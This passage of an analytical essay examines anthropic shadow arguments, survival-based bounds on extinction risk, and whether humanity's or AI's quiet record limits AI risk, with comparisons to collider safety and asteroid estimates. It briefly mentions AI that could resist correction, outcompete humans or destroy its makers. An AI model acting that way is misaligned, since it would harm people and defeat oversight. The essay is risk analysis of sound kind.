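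One in a billion a year is far lower than the survival bound of 1 in 87,000, but it covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet and have nothing to do with human activity. An eruption that killed every human but left fish alive would not count. Tegmark and Bostrom also use the figure to check the safety of particle colliders. They excluded nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology, and concluded that "we still have plenty to worry about".

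### How long it takes to become an observer

For human extinction, the worry is that *Homo sapiens* may always need something like 200,000 years before anyone can date a fossil. If so, anyone who dates a fossil will find that the species has lasted about that long, whatever the extinction rate is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bound. They counted a species as an observer once it could collect reliable data on its own survival. They then took as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers, and worked out what they could still infer from the 200,000-year record. The answer depends on how the time needed to become an observer varies, so they tried four models.

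The simplest has a single step, such as a lucky mutation for language, with the same chance of happening every year. If the step takes 20,000 years on average, the bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens to about 1 in 79,000. If it takes 200,000 years, the bound is about 1 in 58,000. Even if the expected wait is billions of years, it gets no worse than about 1 in 51,000. In that extreme case, the relative likelihood of a yearly rate m changes from e^(−mt) to

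(1 + mt) × e^(−mt),

and the extra factor is too small to rescue high rates. The stricter bound moves even less, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

An almost endless wait does so little damage because a high extinction rate makes observers early as well as rare. Suppose a species like ours faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year and would normally need a million years to produce observers. Nearly all such species die first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any last longer. Their observers would find that their species was about 1,000 years old, whereas ours is about 200,000 years old.

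In two further models, the chance of observers appearing rises over time, perhaps because the population grows, or observers appear only after several steps happen in order. Both models give a larger bias, but the bias is serious only under extreme assumptions. For humans to expect a 200,000-year record at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, the second model needs 16 steps, each taking ten million years on average. The chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years would then be far below one in a trillion.

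In the remaining model, the waiting time is fixed rather than random. Only the years after the wait count as evidence, so a wait of 190,000 years leaves 10,000 years of evidence and gives a bound of about 1 in 4,300. A wait of the full 200,000 years gives no bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as implausible. They consider an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years before observers appear. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, though the paper prints 1 in 200 million. Anyone who explains our existence by such extreme luck should also consider other kinds, such as observers appearing unusually quickly. Unless the odds against that are also in the hundreds of millions, most observers would have a short history behind them. The corrected figure makes the argument slightly stronger.

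They also point out that modern behaviour appeared at different times in different places. There is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is reasonable evidence against a fixed timetable, but dating fossils takes far more advanced abilities than making art, and no human group went quickly from one to the other.

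### Survival is evidence too

Everyone cited so far accepts that the bias is real, but they disagree about how to correct for it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, because a long history without a fatal catastrophe is evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and this exactly offsets survivors' tendency to see too few of them.

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines a planet with one inhabitant in each generation. An eruption may occur before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Jack lives many generations after the first. He knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to know how often they happen.

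Suppose Jack is in the eleventh generation, an eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival, and he finds exactly one eruption in the record. He is considering whether the chance of an eruption in each generation is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

Jack should consider both that life survived and that it saw exactly one eruption. The probability of surviving eleven generations is 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower, which favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. A believer in the shadow would tell Jack, correctly, that survivors on a planet with the higher rate should expect to find about one eruption. If life has survived, the probability of finding exactly one is 39% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower, which favours the higher rate by nearly 4 to 1. Together, the two facts favour the lower rate by 72 to 1.

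Now take a coin, toss it eleven times and get one head. Compared with a fair coin, the result favours a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 by 72 to 1. Jack gets exactly the same odds as the coin-tosser. In general, if there were k eruptions in n generations and P is the chance of each, the probability of the whole record is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor, the chance that life survived all k eruptions, does not depend on P, so it gives no evidence for one rate over another. Jack can therefore estimate P from the frequency he sees, just as he would if the eruptions had posed no threat to life.

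The factor of 5.5 therefore correctly describes how far the survivors' record will fall short of a known rate, but people with a record want to infer the rate from it. Thomas compares confusing these two problems to ignoring how common a disease is when reading a test result. He admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to make out, and their passage about the factor of 5.5 leaves it unclear whether the "initial estimate" is the observed frequency.

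Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow seems convincing because people have misleading comparisons in mind. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish, the catch is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But suppose an expert designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. What matters is what the facts support, not whether the person could have gathered different ones.

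He also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies Earth. Her existence never depended on Earth escaping a fatal eruption, so nobody would object if she took Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything that Jill knows about Earth. They differ only in that he can say "I am Jack" and she can say "I am Jill", and it is hard to see how this could be relevant to how often fatal eruptions happen.

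Toby Crisford had made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than expected from the true rate. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and once people have counted the catastrophes in their past, the sky's colour gives them no further evidence about the rate.

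If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were too cautious because they took the species' survival through the waiting period as given instead of counting it as evidence. Counting it restores the original bound of 1 in 87,000, even in the model with a fixed wait. The same change to Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation also tightens their bound. The shortest average interval between events that we cannot exclude at 95% confidence rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

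Crisford uses Russian roulette to argue that we should not treat our own existence as certain merely because we could not have observed anything else. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If survival were no evidence of which gun you hold, you would have no reason to prefer keeping it to switching. But if you plan to keep it, you have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if you plan to switch, because switching guarantees a turn with the dangerous gun.

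Jonas Moss gave the statistician's version of this defence in a comment on Crisford's post. He compared us to someone who sees only worlds with a blue sky because another person has thrown the rest away. To that observer, the sky's colour would carry no information. The comparison fails if there is only one world and nobody is selecting, and Moss withdrew his objection after the exchange about roulette.

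### Does the answer depend on how we count observers?

When Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper in a forum post, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter named Trammell worked through a very small example. The yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally plausible at the start. The expected risk for the coming year is therefore 30%. One year passes and everyone is still alive. Survival had a probability of 50% at the high risk and 90% at the low one, so the probability that the risk is high falls from 50% to

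0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%.

The expected risk for the next year is now 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 24%. A single quiet year has lowered it somewhat, as one would expect.

Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from being one observer among many, so we should check the result against the two leading rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some suitable group. (Philosophers call this group a reference class, but here it consists of observers, not past disasters.) Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.

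Suppose that Trammell's world can last at most two years and has one observer in each. Under self-sampling, a high-risk world has a 1/2 chance of reaching the second year, and you then have a 1/2 chance of being the second observer, so the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a low-risk world, it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The probability of high risk, given that you are the second observer, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.45), which is again 36%. Self-indication also gives 36%, because it gives longer-lasting worlds extra weight for having more observers, and this cancels the halving.

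If there might be a third year, self-indication still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives 40%. The extra four percentage points come from the people who might live later, not from the catastrophe that did not happen. This is a small case of what philosophers call the doomsday argument.

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under self-sampling, you are a thousand times as likely to find yourself at your place in the order of births if the total is the smaller one, so your place is strong evidence that humanity will end soon. Under self-indication, the larger total starts with a thousand times as much weight, which cancels that effect. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) confirms that the argument for an early end is "completely canceled" if we treat ourselves as random picks from all observers who might exist. It also finds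 that the argument returns in a weaker form if there are many civilisations, though the conclusion is only mildly pessimistic for many reasonable starting assumptions.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes the cancellation. It argues that giving extra weight to populous universes does not avoid the doomsday argument once we consider how observers might be spread through space, and it puts the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or roughly 18% over a century. The self-indication assumption is also awkward because it lets a philosopher become almost certain that the universe is crowded without looking at it. But we can reject the anthropic shadow without settling this dispute. The doomsday argument is about how many people will live after us. In Trammell's two-year world, where nobody comes later, survival is evidence of lower risk under both rules.

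To preserve the shadow, you would need a rule that first picks a year, then picks a world in which somebody is alive that year, and gives dangerous worlds no less weight even though so few of them last that long. Trammell doubted that anyone would endorse such a rule. Thomas argues differently, without relying on either assumption. He thinks people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, and that their confidence about a coin toss should not depend on a theory about how many people exist. He concedes that others may contest this choice.

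### Many planets and fragile planets

The anthropic shadow argument is more likely to hold if the universe contains a huge number of inhabited planets. Some will then survive by luck however frequent catastrophes are, so the fact that somebody survived is no evidence that they are rare.

We can extend Trammell's example to 1,000 planets, each with one observer a year. In the high-risk universe, 500 planets reach the second year, compared with 900 in the low-risk universe. You find yourself in the second year.

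| Whom you treat yourself as a random pick from | High-risk universe | Low-risk universe | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible observers (self-indication) | 500 second-year observers | 900 second-year observers | 36% |
| All observers in your universe (self-sampling) | 500 of 1,500 | 900 of 1,900 | 41% |
| Only the second-year observers in your universe (self-sampling) | 500 of 500 | 900 of 900 | 50% |

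The full shadow appears only in the last row. Survival makes no difference there because the group leaves out everyone who could have lived at another time. Crisford reached the same conclusion with a more general model. In it, the shadow appeared only if he assumed that there are many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history.

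The assumption about planets may well be true, but the choice of group is hard to justify. Crisford asks whether "the same point" means 4.5 billion years into a planet's development, 3.7 billion years into the history of life, or 100,000 years after language began. He also notes that Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of the shadow, has argued elsewhere that such conclusions should be taken seriously only if they hold for a range of reasonable groups. The many-planets version does not meet that standard.

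Turchin (2022), writing with two anonymous co-authors, defends the anthropic shadow and draws a new conclusion from it. He is not very worried about natural catastrophes themselves, because even with a strong shadow, Earth would probably stay habitable for millions of years. But he thinks we probably live on a planet where some disaster is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. He calls this "anthropic fragility" and compares it to an over-inflated balloon, which may hold for a while if nobody touches it but burst at a pinprick. He thinks the climate may be fragile in this way, because warming could cross an unknown threshold and tip the planet into a far hotter state. The idea does not apply to asteroids, since people cannot accidentally make a large impact more likely.

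Turchin responds to the self-indication reply with an example. He imagines a natural reactor in the Earth's core that has a 50% chance of exploding in every 100 million years. Earth's chance of surviving the 45 such periods so far would be about 1 in 35 trillion. In another universe, the chance of an explosion is 50% in every 200 million years. By now that universe would have about six million times as many surviving planets (Turchin prints 500 million), so we would expect to be in it. He grants this, but replies that every habitable planet may need some minimum amount of luck. If no safer kind of planet exists, our survival cannot show that we are on one.

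This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't need the anthropic shadow. Evidence that all habitable planets are fragile would have to come from studying planets. Turchin cites some, including Tyrrell's computer simulations, in which chance helped determine whether Earth-like planets stayed habitable. If those simulations are right, they are as good a reason for Jill on Mars to believe in fragility as for anyone on Earth. Without them, a long and fairly stable history remains evidence of a fairly stable planet.

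He also argues that only people who understand the selection effect should count as observers, which would mean there were none until about 50 years ago. This is the same very narrow group as in the last row of the table, and it is no better justified here.

But Turchin's balloon analogy contains a good argument that does not depend on who is left to observe it. If a balloon has not burst, we know its limit is above the present pressure, but not how far above. Similarly, warm periods in the distant past are evidence that Earth can tolerate those temperatures, and Turchin is wrong to dismiss them as survivors' luck. They are much weaker evidence about today's warming if, as he says, Earth has never warmed this fast.

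### AI's own record

The absence of an AI catastrophe is evidence about the risk, though people sometimes argue that it isn't, because nobody would be here to discuss a catastrophe if there had been one. *Anthropics made easy?* describes the same mistake in arguments about the cold war. If we are discussing the cold war, humanity must have survived it, however dangerous it was. But this only means that the probability of survival, given that we are discussing it, is 1. The question is how dangerous the cold war was, given that we survived, and our survival is evidence about that.

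Suppose that over the past ten years AI has posed a yearly extinction risk of either 10% or 0.1%, and that both seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving those ten years was 35% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower, so the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 26%. Someone who began 90% sure of the higher risk should still be 76% sure. The record is evidence, but it is too short to settle much. The method that gave an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year from 200,000 years of human survival gives an upper bound of 23% a year from ten years.

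The argument also barely applies to disasters that are unlikely to kill everyone. An AI system that shut down a country's power grid, or helped somebody start an epidemic that killed a million people, would leave billions of survivors. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and a 1% chance of killing everyone once it happens, Ćirković's factor for how much survivors underestimate its probability is only 1.005. Even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow has no reason to disregard the record of AI accidents short of extinction.

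We may have survived AI so far only by luck, but our survival can't be evidence for that. For the cold war, there is other evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". People can check such an estimate against documents and testimony. To support a comparable claim about AI, we would need an episode in which a system nearly caused a catastrophe and luck prevented it.

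Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) applies the anthropic shadow to the future. He assumes for the sake of argument that this is legitimate, and that human-level AI is close, dangerous and hard to make safe. On those assumptions, most possible worlds soon die out, while the surviving worlds contain vast numbers of people who remember or simulate our time. Using a version of self-sampling that treats each moment of experience as a random pick from all such moments, he concludes that we are probably in a world that survives. Since he expects AI on its present course to be fatal, he infers that something may interrupt that course by the early 2030s. His leading candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, and a biological attack linked to AI.

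This does not follow even if surviving worlds deserve extra weight. That weight would also go to worlds that survive without a war because AI turns out to be easier to control than Karlin fears. He predicts a disaster because he largely rules out such worlds from the start. His argument also depends on the simulations. Without them, self-sampling would instead count against worlds with enormous futures, because hardly anyone in such a world would live this early. Karlin also gives ordinary reasons to fear a war over Taiwan, such as China's military growth and the race to build advanced AI. Those reasons deserve attention, but the anthropic argument does not strengthen them.

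A simpler reason for caution about AI's record survives all of these objections. The systems that people fear most may be more capable than any that companies have built. If the danger begins only above some level of capability, a very dangerous technology and a fairly safe one would have produced the same quiet record so far. Similarly, a bridge that has carried cars for ten years may still fail under its first heavy lorry. This argument depends only on which systems people have tried, so Jill could reach the same conclusion from Mars.

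## Can a record of surviving nature limit the risk from AI?

Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk of extinction can plausibly be. People also draw two opposite conclusions about AI from it, and both need a premise that the survival record cannot establish. Some conclude that the risk from AI must be tiny, because a species that has lasted this long is evidently hard to kill. Others conclude that AI is probably the greater danger, because the natural risk is so low.

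### Two opposite inferences

In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, so the commenter started from a chance of 1 in 100,000 for any ten-year period. The commenter cut this a hundredfold because humans seem much more resilient than other mammals. Humans live all over the globe, and the usual causes of mammal extinction, competition from other species and changes in climate, seem far less likely to wipe them out. The blogger who had started the discussion thought there was a 1 or 2% chance that AI would kill everyone.

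Mammal species last very roughly a million years, and humans are probably harder to wipe out than most. But using this record to limit the risk from AI also assumes that the next ten years will resemble the ones in which those mammals lived and died. People who worry about AI deny this. No mammal in the fossil record built a machine that might outthink it. Similarly, an insurer could not use a parish register from 1700 to price car accidents, even though it is good evidence about deaths from smallpox.

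The hundredfold cut is also hard to justify from the record. A chance of 1 in 10 million over ten years is 1 in 100 million a year. Establishing a rate that low with the method used for the survival bound would require about 230 million years of survival, roughly as long as mammals have existed.

The commenter said they would change their mind if an AI catastrophe killed a million people in a year, or if a quantitative model that used real data gave a high estimate of the risk. Naming such evidence in advance is good practice. But waiting for a million deaths is safe only if a catastrophe of that size would come before one that humanity could not survive.

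Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who derived the survival bound, make a careful version of the opposite inference. They write that a low enough natural risk implies a higher relative risk from human activity, and they conclude that human-made extinction risks are "likely greater than natural ones". The bound alone could not support this conclusion, because a natural risk of 1 in a million per year would leave the same fossil record whether AI is harmless or about to kill everyone.

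The paper therefore adds separate evidence, including Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were at least one in three. If 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most conservative upper bound on natural risk, 1 in 14,000. The nuclear figure depends on Kennedy's guess and the assumed 0.1%, and the fossil record provides only the natural bound for comparison. The paper makes no such estimate for AI and only advises caution before dismissing the risk.

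The bound does help someone who already has an estimate of the total risk. If that estimate is 1 in 1,000 a year, nature can account for at most about 1% of it, and the rest must come from dangers that people create or make worse. But you can't use the bound to work out how much of the rest comes from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI or anything else, or to check whether the 1 in 1,000 estimate is right.

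### Four years without an AI catastrophe

The same survival formula can be applied to AI's own record. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought modern AI to the public, in November 2022, about four years ago. To find the extinction rate at which four years of survival would have had a 10% chance, solve

e^(−4m) = 0.1, so m = 2.303 / 4 ≈ 0.58 a year.

At rates this high, the yearly probability is well below the rate. A rate of 0.58 means a 44% chance of extinction each year, which leaves about a 1-in-10 chance of surviving four years. Under the stricter standard, a relative likelihood of one in a million, the record excludes only yearly chances above 97%, which everyone in the debate can reject without four years of data.

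Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 2,300 years of survival. Counting from 1956, when researchers named the field, gives 70 years and a bound of about 3% a year, but most of those years are weak evidence about current systems because AI programs could then do little outside a laboratory. If the danger began with the systems of the past year, there is only one year of evidence, which excludes only yearly chances above 90%.

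The 200,000 years of human survival cannot tighten these bounds, because a long record limits only the average extinction rate over the whole period. Suppose that nature posed no risk and that AI has produced an extinction rate of 0.1 a year for the past four years. Averaged over 200,000 years, that is 1 in 500,000 a year, well below the bound of 1 in 87,000. But if AI's rate continued, humanity would have only a 5% chance of surviving another 30 years.

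### How quickly the systems are changing

Calculating a bound from four years of AI also assumes that the danger stayed the same throughout, though the systems changed greatly. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI can do, measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year at the older pace and about ten at the newer one.

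The growth rate of AI time horizons seems better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

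A long horizon on a test does not mean that a system can do a job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are "cleaner" than most paid work because a computer can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared projections from such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, he found that the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that use the test results to predict when research will be automated. It matters less here, because the survival formula fails if capabilities are growing quickly, whatever level they started from.

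AI may also be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though METR had no decisive evidence. Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

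None of these figures measures danger. A model that can handle tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as likely to kill anyone, and better safeguards could reduce the risk even as capabilities grow. But suppose, for illustration, that the risk did grow tenfold each year. The coming year would then carry about nine times as much risk as all previous years combined. If the total so far had been 1%, which would be hard to notice, the next year's risk would be about 9%. Even if the risk only doubled each year, the coming year would be slightly more dangerous than the past four combined. A record without catastrophes is therefore a poor guide to future risk if that risk might be growing at close to these rates.

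### Past technologies did not end humanity either

A sceptic can appeal to the history of technology instead of the survival record of mammals. People have invented steam engines, dynamite, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, often amid warnings of disaster, and humanity has survived them all. This argument is fairer, since AI is at least a technology too.

We can treat each technology as one trial, with the same unknown chance p of causing extinction. If there have been 20 such trials, a relative likelihood of 0.1 corresponds to

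(1 − p)^20 = 0.1, so p ≈ 11%.

With 100 technologies the bound falls to 2.3%, which is still consistent with the blogger's 1 or 2%. And 100 is a generous count, because most inventions could not have killed everybody. Surviving the steam engine is little evidence about a technology that could cause extinction. If only nuclear weapons and engineered diseases belong on the list, there have been two trials, both still under way, and the bound is 68%.

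However, the history of technology does count against the argument that AI is dangerous only because it is new, powerful and poorly understood. The same reasoning would have predicted disaster from many technologies that turned out to be manageable. This objection does not apply to arguments based on something specific to AI, such as the possibility that it could resist correction.

The record also supports some optimism that people learn from accidents. Steam boilers used to explode often, and engineers and governments responded with better designs and inspections. We can reasonably expect people to respond to AI accidents in the same way, as long as they survive the first serious one and can still change the system afterwards. The history of boilers gives no evidence about whether those conditions hold for AI.

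### Where nature does limit a human-made risk

Sometimes what people plan to do has already happened in nature, more violently. The clearest case is the particle collider. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, accelerates protons almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Before it began operating, critics feared that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself.

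The main reply appeals to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. When a cosmic ray of energy E hits a proton at rest, the energy available for making new particles is about

√(2Em),

where m is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, roughly a billion electronvolts. To match the collider's 14 trillion electronvolts, a cosmic ray needs about 10^17. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, note that some cosmic rays exceed 10^20. If collisions of this kind could destroy planets or stars, nature should have been destroying them for billions of years.

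The argument also has to account for the speed of whatever a collision creates, not just the collision's energy. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps most of the ray's forward speed, whereas collider beams meet head-on, so some of the debris may be nearly at rest. An electrically charged black hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is evidence that such black holes are harmless. A neutral one might fly straight through, so the Earth could have survived countless fast black holes and still be vulnerable to a slow one.

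Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars, because they are dense enough to stop fast-moving black holes. The collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, and the danger depends on the distance over which those dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 billionths of a metre, a black hole trapped in the Earth would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 billionths, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the collider would be dangerous.

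*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the attempts to stop the collider, looks for weak points in this evidence. Neutron stars have magnetic fields that can drain a cosmic ray's energy before it arrives. White dwarfs are less dense than neutron stars, and some also have strong magnetic fields, so not every white dwarf counts as evidence. These points are correct, but the physicists needed only enough suitable stars, and they had calculated both effects, using worst-case assumptions wherever they were unsure.

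The cosmic-ray argument is strong because we know that very similar collisions have occurred in nature, at higher energies and in enormous numbers. Physicists can also calculate how the products would behave, and we would notice if a star had been destroyed. A similar argument about AI would have to meet the same conditions.

### When the argument may be wrong

Even a good argument from nature cannot justify unlimited confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater.

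Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X if A is true. What people need is the probability of X, which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. You think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the overall probability of disaster, making it about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would barely change the overall probability.

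A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics papers may be more reliable, but their arguments can be long. About 30 steps went into the estimate that an earlier collider in New York had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous strangelet. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

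The flaw may be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

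Ord and colleagues also count the New York collider's safety case as flawed, because it ignored the fact that only survivors can look back at the record. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. If Thomas is right that survivors don't need to correct for this, the mistake was in the correction. Either way, experts missed an error in a careful argument about the end of the world.

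The best remedy is to have several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once, that any that did not should stay charged and so stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and that the survival of dense stars rules out the remaining dangerous cases. The collider would be a threat only if all of these arguments failed.

Ord and colleagues still thought that the collider's safety report should not be the final word. For illustration, they assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the report's argument and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming a figure that low. This seems too strict. A flaw in the argument does not create a danger, and a disaster would still require black holes that form, fail to evaporate,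 lose their charge and grow quickly. But they are right that somebody has to argue for the low figure.

The formula greatly weakens the estimate based on mammals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that mammal lifespans are the wrong guide to the next decade, and that the risk of extinction over the decade is 1% if they are. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the commenter's figure. Anyone who wants to keep the estimate of 1 in 10 million must be almost certain that the comparison is valid.

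Very high estimates have the same weakness. If an argument gives a 99% chance that AI will kill everyone, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound and the risk is 5% if it is, the overall risk drops to about 80%. A small chance of error changes an estimate of around 10% much less, because that estimate is already moderate.

### Has nature tried anything like AI?

If other civilisations have built advanced AI, the sky might contain evidence of what happened next. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the observation that the space around us seems dead. Life could begin on a planet, become intelligent and spread between the stars, but apparently this hardly ever happens. At least one of these steps must therefore be extremely unlikely, and Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, for example if life rarely begins, or ahead of us.

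Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, considers whether AI is the obstacle that keeps such civilisations rare. They might develop AI and perish before they settle other planets. In that case, we see no sign of other civilisations because many developed AI and none survived it.

But an AI that destroys its makers may outlast them. If it went on to gather energy and materials across the galaxy, astronomers might notice it as easily as they would notice the civilisation it replaced. The fact that they have seen no such activity is some evidence that AI does not commonly kill its makers and then expand conspicuously in our part of the universe, but it is no evidence against AI that kills its makers and stays where it is.

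AI might also spread without attracting attention. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an AI could have good reasons to send out small probes and archives, even if it had no interest in building an empire or claiming territory. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) simulated how many civilisations might exist, and most runs produced a Milky Way containing artificial intelligence. The paper suggests that these machines are not interested in us, but calls its discussion "speculative at best".

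Cosmic rays support a limit on risk because physicists know roughly how many collisions have taken place and what a disaster would look like. For AI, the equivalent is the number of other civilizations that have built it, which could be millions or zero. If life almost never gets as far as building computers, we would see no sign of other civilizations whether AI is safe or lethal. The absence of such signs has too many possible explanations to put a useful limit on the risk in either direction.

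The displacement of one species by another is a closer parallel, and it has happened. Our own lineage probably displaced other human species, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite research on competition with the Neanderthals. This is a problem for the estimate based on mammal lifespans. The commenter listed competition from other species as a usual cause of extinction but set it aside as far less likely to drive humans extinct. People fear that AI could become such a competitor, and a more capable one than humans.

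Still, the cases are few and their outcomes vary. Neanderthals are gone, while chimpanzees and gorillas survive in reduced numbers. The process is also different, because species compete for food and territory with rivals they did not create, whereas companies train AI systems, try to shape their goals and decide whether to run them. Neanderthals had no such influence over *Homo sapiens*. But a rival can be fatal without being hostile. People have wiped out many animals without wanting to, by taking the land they lived on.

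Displacement is therefore good evidence that a more capable competitor can cause extinction, but weak evidence of how likely AI is to do so. Our own survival record doesn't help us estimate that likelihood either, because although *Homo sapiens* has survived eruptions, ice ages and epidemics, in 200,000 years it has probably never lived alongside anything more intelligent than itself.

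## Can an AI catastrophe be given a probability as an asteroid strike can?

Humanity's past puts no useful limit on the risk from AI, so any estimate of that risk needs another basis. Large asteroids once posed a similar problem. Nobody has recorded a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth, but astronomers can calculate how often such impacts happen on average, and few people regard their estimates as guesses.

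### Counting asteroids

To calculate how often asteroids hit the Earth, astronomers need to know how many come near it and how likely each is to hit. Telescopes have found only some of them, but astronomers know how the surveys search and can estimate how many they miss. If a survey would spot half of the asteroids of a given size and orbit, the true number is about twice the number found. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) averaged three such estimates and assumed that surveys had found 46% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. Astronomers knew of 10,502 of these by mid-2023, which implies a total of about 22,800.

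The team then generated five million imaginary asteroids with realistic orbits and followed each one for 150 years with NASA's orbit calculator. Three hit the Earth. The yearly chance for a single asteroid is therefore

3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 in a billion,

and for the whole population it is

22,800 × 0.000000004 ≈ 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000.

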